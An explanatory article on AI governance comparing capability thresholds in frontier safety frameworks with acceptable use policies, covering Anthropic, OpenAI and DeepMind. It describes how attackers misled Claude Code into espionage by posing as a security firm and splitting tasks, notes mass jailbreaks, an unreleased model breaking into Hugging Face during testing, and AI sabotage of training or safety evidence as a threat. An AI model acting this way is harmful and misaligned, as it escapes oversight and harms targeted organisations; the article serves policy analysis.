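# Capability Thresholds and Use Restrictions in AI Governance

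## Two kinds of rule for one model

Capability thresholds and use restrictions are two kinds of rule for limiting general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model's developer says the model needs stronger safeguards. A use restriction forbids or sets conditions on a particular use of a model, whatever the model's ability. AI companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks such as help with biological weapons. They publish their use restrictions in acceptable use policies, also called usage policies, which bind the people who use the models. Some governments have begun to write both kinds of rule into law.

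A researcher whose virus will not grow in her cell cultures might ask a model which step of her protocol is at fault. A landlord might give the same model thirty rental applications and ask it to rank the applicants from most to least reliable.

The virology question worries the company because of what the model could help any user do. Vaccine researchers routinely ask such questions, and someone trying to produce a weapon could ask this one in the same words. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the underlying concern in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when it was called ARC Evals. A person with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and a model that walked novices through laboratory protocols would make that expertise widely available. The danger therefore grows with the quality of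 the answer. Anthropic (2023), the developer of Claude, reasoned this way in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As an example of a model that did not yet call for stronger measures, it described one that could give weapons-related information that a search engine could not, but too unreliably for practical use.

The risk in the landlord's case comes from what he uses the model for. Ranking tenants takes no rare skill, and a weak model or even a spreadsheet with a crude points formula could do it. An applicant may lose a home because the ranking tracks ethnicity or disability, or because the model misread a payslip, and may never find out why. A less able model is no safer and could well be worse, since it will misread more payslips. Testing the model for dangerous abilities would not help, so companies write rules about the application itself. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable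 Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 companies and found explicit prohibitions on discrimination in 21 of them. A company can also permit tenant screening on conditions, for instance that a person reviews every result. An application that a company permits only on such conditions is a high-risk use.

### Developers, deployers and users

The developer of a model is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses someone else's model in a product or a decision, and the user is whoever sends the request. These roles can overlap. A landlord who types into a chatbot is its user, and he is also a deployer if he lets the answer guide his choice of tenant. If he instead subscribes to tenant-screening software that runs on the same model, the software company is a deployer too, and the developer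 may never have heard of him. A footnote to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes a similar ambiguity, explaining that the "user" can be either the programmer who builds an application or the person who ends up using it. The rental applicants have none of these roles. They have not agreed to any terms and may not have been told about the model.

How much a developer can see of a model's use depends on how people access it. A developer can keep the model on computers that it or a partner controls and let people reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then check each request, block it or close the account. Alternatively, it can release the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download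 an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but requests do not pass through the developer's systems. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's April 2024 comparison, 12 openly released the weights of their main models.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers usually combine several, which would apply to the virology question at different stages. Some are put in place before the researcher types anything. The developer may have removed certain material from the training data, since training on virology papers, for example, may make a model better at potentially harmful tasks in biology. It will also have trained the model to refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual method,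 in which people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they rate highly. In a further step, adversarial training, the developer creates prompts designed to trick the model into misbehaving and trains it to handle them properly.

Once the researcher sends her question, a classifier may check it. A classifier is a smaller automated model that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks some of them. Monitoring covers a longer period of activity. Someone can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, and the developer is more likely to notice if it looks at many requests together. If it finds misuse, it can limit or ban the account.

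Users still sometimes get past these measures. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public, each of which made a model break its developer's rules on acceptable behaviour. They suggest that preventing some harms may take several layers of protection at once, such as safety training, filters on the model's input and output, and content monitoring.

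The remaining safeguard, security of the weights, defends against theft. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring and could retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. The developer can also aim refusal training, classifiers and account bans at tenant screening, but securing the weights does very little to protect rental applicants.

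Deciding whom to refuse is harder for the virology question than for the landlord's, because the landlord's request makes his purpose plain. The virology question is dual-use, meaning that the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses and the request alone does not show which the person has in mind. Bengio and colleagues give another example, a user who asks about the main weaknesses of national strategies for responding to biological threats. A good answer could serve teaching and defence but could also inform an attacker. A developer that has only the text to go on must either help some people it would rather not help or turn away some it would like to serve. It can avoid part of that choice through verified access, in which it checks users who state a purpose and then gives them a model with fewer blocks.

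### From usage guidelines to safety frameworks

Acceptable use policies are older than language models. Websites, cloud services, employers and schools have long had them, and Klyman notes that some public libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns on their 3D printers. An early example among commercial language models was GPT-3, which OpenAI (2020) offered through an API in June 2020, at first to a limited group of customers. The company said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigning). It also reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. One of OpenAI's three reasons for not releasing the weights was that it could not adjust access to a released model that turned out to have harmful applications.

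In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for customers in supported countries and published nine categories of prohibited content, including hate, self-harm, political campaigning, spam and malware. The list also included adult content because the company's system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, but OpenAI said it planned to allow some adult content as the system improved. By March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and malware, but it also encountered spam promoting dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies.

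Two years later, Klyman could collect policies from developers in North America, Europe, China and the Middle East. Each developer had made its restrictions legally binding by putting them in its terms of service or in the model's copyright licence. Unlike these acceptable use policies, a model card, the information sheet that accompanies many models, is not an enforceable contract, though it may list uses the developer did not intend.

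Frontier safety frameworks began in September 2023 with a different worry, that developers might soon build models too dangerous for their existing protections. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The organisation now called METR proposed that each developer adopt what it called a responsible scaling policy. In it, the developer would state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying models, or stop building more capable ones, until the protections improved.

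METR gives an example close to the virology question. If a model could increase the risk from biological weapons, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get help with such weapons from it and that malicious actors could not steal its weights. A developer that could not keep users from getting this help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. METR expected such voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

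Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic modelled its rising safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In its announcement of the framework (2023), the company told customers that the change would not alter current uses of Claude. But the two kinds of document were connected from the start, because the measures Anthropic listed for its existing models included maintaining and enforcing an acceptable use policy.

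By May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of their own. That month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to promise the same. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

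The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If no measure could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define their thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context in which people would use the model. They also agreed to report publicly the "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of their models, a subject that acceptable use policies cover.

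The deadline seems to have had an effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The December 2025 edition again counted twelve. Nine of those contained capability thresholds in the strict sense, while Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had organised theirs differently. By then, four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

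*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still relied on METR's count of twelve frameworks in mid-2026. The frameworks change more often than their number does. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and May 2026, all since replaced by version 3.4. Publication is also no longer purely voluntary, because a California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains.

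The large American developers publish both acceptable use policies and safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all appear in Klyman's comparison of use policies and in METR's list of frameworks, as does Cohere of Canada. Developers elsewhere often have use rules but no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a graded review of nine companies, found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu) had published no safety framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek's and Mistral's terms had included binding use restrictions since at least April 2024.

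## Capability thresholds and where they fail

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a chemistry graduate through producing a nerve agent. It leaves out who is asking and how likely an attack is. It differs from the risk, compute and outcome thresholds that also come up in debates about AI.

A risk threshold defines how much harm is too much. For example, a developer might decide that its model may not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws use compute thresholds because a developer can calculate this number before training ends, but two models trained with the same number of operations can differ considerably in capability. To set an outcome threshold, a developer starts with a catastrophe and works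 back to the model. In its 2025 framework, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes, sketched scenarios that could lead to each, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out.

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They considered risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. A developer can test whether a model helps a student write a workable plan to poison a city, but not how many students want to do so. They therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

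### From threat model to release

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause a catastrophe, how they might do it, and what stops them today. If a lack of expertise stops most would-be makers of biological weapons, the danger begins when a model can supply that expertise. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) follows this reasoning. A system crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to use them.

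The developer then tests the model. A set of exam questions on virology is quick to run, while a trial in which volunteers do laboratory work with and without the model can take months. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, since an attacker would try to do the same. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Its original policy had also required a buffer, set at a sixfold margin of further scaling, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the danger point. The company dropped the sixfold figure because it could not confidently predict such margins with its methods.

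Some models score too high on the tests for the developer to call them safe, but not high enough to show that they are dangerous. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has dealt with this by requiring the company to make the case that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold, rather than wait for it to fail a test chosen in advance. If the company cannot make that case, it applies the stronger safeguards anyway.

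Company leaders make the decision, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an outside reviewer a veto. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations under the oversight of a board committee.

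The threshold also determines which safeguards the developer needs and when. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical it needs safeguards during development as well, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused work on Astra. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that samples every token, the small pieces of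 text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing the model needs.

By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. Even the highest threshold in a framework therefore sets conditions rather than a ban, and the company decides when it has met them.

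### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a four-row table. Each row lists what the company plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

The first row is the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced in 2025. It recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold be able to make a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

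The second threshold covers new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised it in May 2026. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends much more for the industry, including security roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which should make even well-staffed attackers unlikely to steal a model's weights.

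The third row concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

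The last row covers automated research. In principle it extends to fields such as energy and weapons development, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. The company meets this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

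For this stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. It recommends that the industry go further, and that developers should be able to show that neither their own staff, including the chief executive, nor even teams backed by the most capable states could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

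The test of pace measures a company's progress rather than any one model's ability, which puts it close to an outcome threshold. This led to two confusing statements in November 2026. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. On November 10, it said in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true.

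OpenAI uses its two levels in each of three categories. The definitions date from April 2025, when the company promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to focus more sharply on the most important risks.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
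| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

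According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI still classified Astra under the framework when it released the model in September.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the level for weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition mixes ability with risk, since expected harm depends on how many people would try to cause it. AI research has two levels, one for substantially accelerating progress and another for fully automating the work of a research team at comparable cost. DeepMind pairs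 its levels with security recommendations on RAND's scale, from level 2 for weapons to level 4 for automated research.

All three companies place their first biological threshold at roughly the same point, where a model helps non-experts. They differ more on which other capabilities should have a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, and only DeepMind has one for manipulation.

### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

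Anthropic's earlier commitments were simpler and did not depend on what other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

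On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while the rest continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

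Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that clear evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence had been ambiguous, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, which would protect against the most capable states' highest-priority operations, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own upper levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

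Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same case, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does. If there are several close rivals and some are careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

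The new policy constrains Anthropic less than the old one did, and it is weakest where competition is strongest. The company argues that a promise it could not keep, or could keep only by ceasing to compete, would not have made the world safer. It has also committed to publishing its goals, grading itself on them and reporting where it falls short of its own recommendations. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

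Anthropic can still pause when the policy does not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections under the older policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

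Anthropic began preparing for ASL-3 well before any model came close to requiring it. In October 2024 it published plans that included several layers of protection against misuse and many security measures, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic announced the activation on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One piece of evidence came from a trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests, participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, averaged 42 per cent. A written plan is still far from a working weapon, and the averages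 are uncertain because the groups were so small.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. The new ASL-3 protections included classifiers aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests and limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

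Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario involved many people having access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument is reasonable for a threat from amateurs, but Anthropic was still free to change the standard about a week before it had to meet it.

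In its February 2026 review, Anthropic counted the activation as a success because the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers and it had been able to apply the whole standard at reasonable cost. But the original question about biology was still open. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

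### Ability as a proxy for risk

Critics object that a capability threshold measures the wrong thing. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get the materials they need, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A model with the same capabilities poses less risk when its use is strictly monitored than when anyone can download it for free.

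Experts can agree about a model's risk and still be unsure whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with the company that these posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the automated-research threshold already.

METR calls that threshold an "early warning", and this is the best defence of using ability as a proxy. A warning is useful if it comes before the harm, even when the risk is still low. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also argued that a company needs something it can test. Nobody can measure how many people might attempt a biological attack next year, so a rule that required a reliable estimate of the total risk might never take effect.

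Anthropic has moved partly towards the critics' position. In its Risk Reports, it now assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This includes factors that a threshold leaves out, but it requires far more judgement from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. The policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers models beyond the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to assess its conclusions.

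### Uncertainty near the threshold

A threshold is easy to apply when a model is far below it, but much harder when the model is close. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

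Anthropic kept changing the definition. In April it clarified that doubling the rate of progress did not mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it so much that the overall pace did not rise. Its reason was that the threshold should capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself. This reading is defensible, and it makes the threshold harder to cross. The company admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

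In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the unredacted version and calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. No evaluation method is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2 with any confidence. Outsiders had even less information, because Anthropic had redacted some of the forecasts, which it thought could help other developers move faster.

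The usual answer is that a developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold should act as though it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's first response to Astra followed the same logic. This precaution works well when the additional safeguards are practical. It is much less attractive when they would take years to build or would mean stopping development, and the uncertainty then becomes an argument for waiting.

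Precaution also fails if the developer is confident and wrong. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin, the company had underestimated what it could do. This is more serious than ambiguity near a threshold, because when safeguards depend on an estimate of ability, an underestimate removes the protection that might have revealed the mistake. OpenAI has since made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on all models above a certain level of ability. A simpler rule like this requires less precise judgement, although someone still has to set the level.

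### Serious harm without a crossed threshold

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The company banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

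In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, attackers used Claude Code for cyberattacks, a danger for which Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold at any level, so no test of those abilities could trigger stronger safeguards. People often cite the case as proof that a model below every threshold can do serious harm, but the model may have had ASL-3 protections. Claude Code could run on several models at the time, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which had those protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had the ordinary ASL-2 ones. The name of the tool does not settle which model the attackers used. The classification matters less than it seems, however, because ASL-3 was a response to the danger of weapons.

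A framework can therefore fail because it has no threshold for a particular danger, and more accurate evaluations would not have helped. Version 3.4 still has no row for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for them. Anyone who relies on a framework to judge a model's safety needs to know which dangers it leaves out.

A developer can reply that safety frameworks cover only catastrophes. An attack on thirty targets with a few successful intrusions is serious, but far less so than the thousands of deaths Anthropic had in mind when it wrote its first policy. Anthropic says its usage policy addresses other concerns, and account monitoring exposed the campaign. This is a good reason not to expect thresholds to prevent every crime, but it also means that much of the protection against ordinary harm has to come from other measures. In this case, those measures worked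 only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

### The same ability in different settings

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the frameworks' broader assumption that safety can be judged from the model alone. They argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be no different from ordinary marketing. The danger comes from the linked website, which isn't shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless to honest businesses that want marketing emails.

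They concluded that many defences belong outside the model. Email services, for example, can scan for malicious links whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The espionage campaign fits their argument well, since its individual tasks resembled legitimate security testing. Claude lacked the most important information, that the systems' owners had not agreed to a test.

The argument is less convincing as a case against testing abilities at all. If a model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon, no user or setting will make it dangerous in that way, so testing can rule out some risks without considering context. Once a model does have the ability, the danger depends on context, and a threshold is useful mainly as a signal to look at who has access and what else protects the public. Developers are losing the ability to rule out risks through testing, since Anthropic can no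 longer rule out serious help with biology with quick tests.

The frameworks already make some allowance for context. From October 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required intensive adversarial testing for models open to the general public, but let the company rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. The current policy goes further. Its sabotage threshold, listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. A company could cross that threshold by giving a model more responsibility, even if the model's abilities did not change.

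### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and three colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from established risk management practice in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, what it does to reduce them, and how it governs the whole process.

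The twelve frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among them for each criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies lacked quantitative limits on acceptable risk, systematic ways of looking for unknown risks, and capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

The grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria also reward numerical limits on risk, which Koessler and her colleagues favoured as a foundation but considered hard to apply reliably. Their absence still matters, because without a stated level of tolerable risk, an outsider can check whether a developer followed its threshold but not whether the threshold was in the right place. The lack of clear conditions for pausing is easier to fix, since a company only has to write them down and accept the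 consequences. Less than three months after the study appeared, Anthropic moved in the other direction by making its promise to pause depend on its competitors.

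## Use restrictions and where they fail

Safety frameworks leave most everyday harm to acceptable use policies, which bind users through a developer's terms of service or a model's licence. Breaking such a policy breaches an agreement with the company, but not necessarily the law. The company's usual remedy is to limit or end the user's access. The agreement also shifts responsibility onto users. Klyman notes that Meta's Llama licences required users to protect Meta against third-party claims over how they used the model. He expects businesses to take such terms seriously because they fear legal trouble, but doubts that the terms change what the average individual does.

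Use policies contain three kinds of rule. A flat prohibition applies whatever precautions the user takes. Anthropic, for example, prohibits using Claude to decide whether a prisoner should get early release. A conditional permission allows a use if the user takes certain steps, such as having a doctor check a diagnosis before the patient receives it. An access rule limits who may use the model, and it can exclude people whose purposes are harmless. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so a historian there who connects through a foreign server to translate old letters is breaking the rules.

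To enforce a prohibition, a developer usually has to know what the user is trying to do. To enforce a conditional permission, it needs to know what happened after the model answered. A rule about who may use the model depends on the user's identity and location, which have little to do with the conversation.

### Anthropic's policy in November 2026

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic had published it five weeks earlier and said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of the changes clarified existing rules. The policy binds everyone who sends requests to Claude, including companies that build products on it and the people who use those products.

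Anthropic groups its universal prohibitions under fifteen headings. Several protect people directly from violence and hatred, child exploitation, cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, invasions of privacy, and fraud. Others protect critical infrastructure, computer networks, and elections. Two deal with deception, one covering disinformation and the other, new in 2026, covering campaigns that hide who is behind a message. The rest concern weapons, illegal activity, surveillance and law enforcement, sexually explicit content, and abuse of Anthropic's own platform.

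Many of these prohibitions depend on facts that a request may not reveal. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a security researcher may look for flaws in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation, and a user may track someone's movements only with that person's consent. The ban on weapons depends less on circumstances. For example, nobody may use Claude to make a biological agent more lethal, easier to transmit or harder to treat. The virologist whose cultures will not grow is not asking for any of those things, but someone who wanted them might start with the same question.

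The high-risk requirements apply to recommendations in eleven areas.

| Area | What the requirements cover |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights or a specific legal matter; documents for someone to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment and medication, including for mental health |
| Finance | Personal recommendations of specific investments; personal tax advice and tax returns |
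| Credit | Decisions on loans and their terms; credit scores used for them |
| Insurance | Pricing policies, deciding claims and coverage, cancelling policies |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; evictions and foreclosures |
| Employment | Screening and hiring; setting hours or pay; evaluating, disciplining and dismissing workers |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams, professional licences, findings of academic misconduct |
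| Healthcare access | Places on waiting lists; eligibility for treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, and the amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil and administrative cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

Criminal justice is missing from the table because Anthropic prohibits such decisions altogether, even with a human reviewer.

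In each of the eleven areas, a qualified person must meaningfully review Claude's recommendation before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation, the authority to change it, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer also remains responsible for the result. The user must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped to produce it, but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

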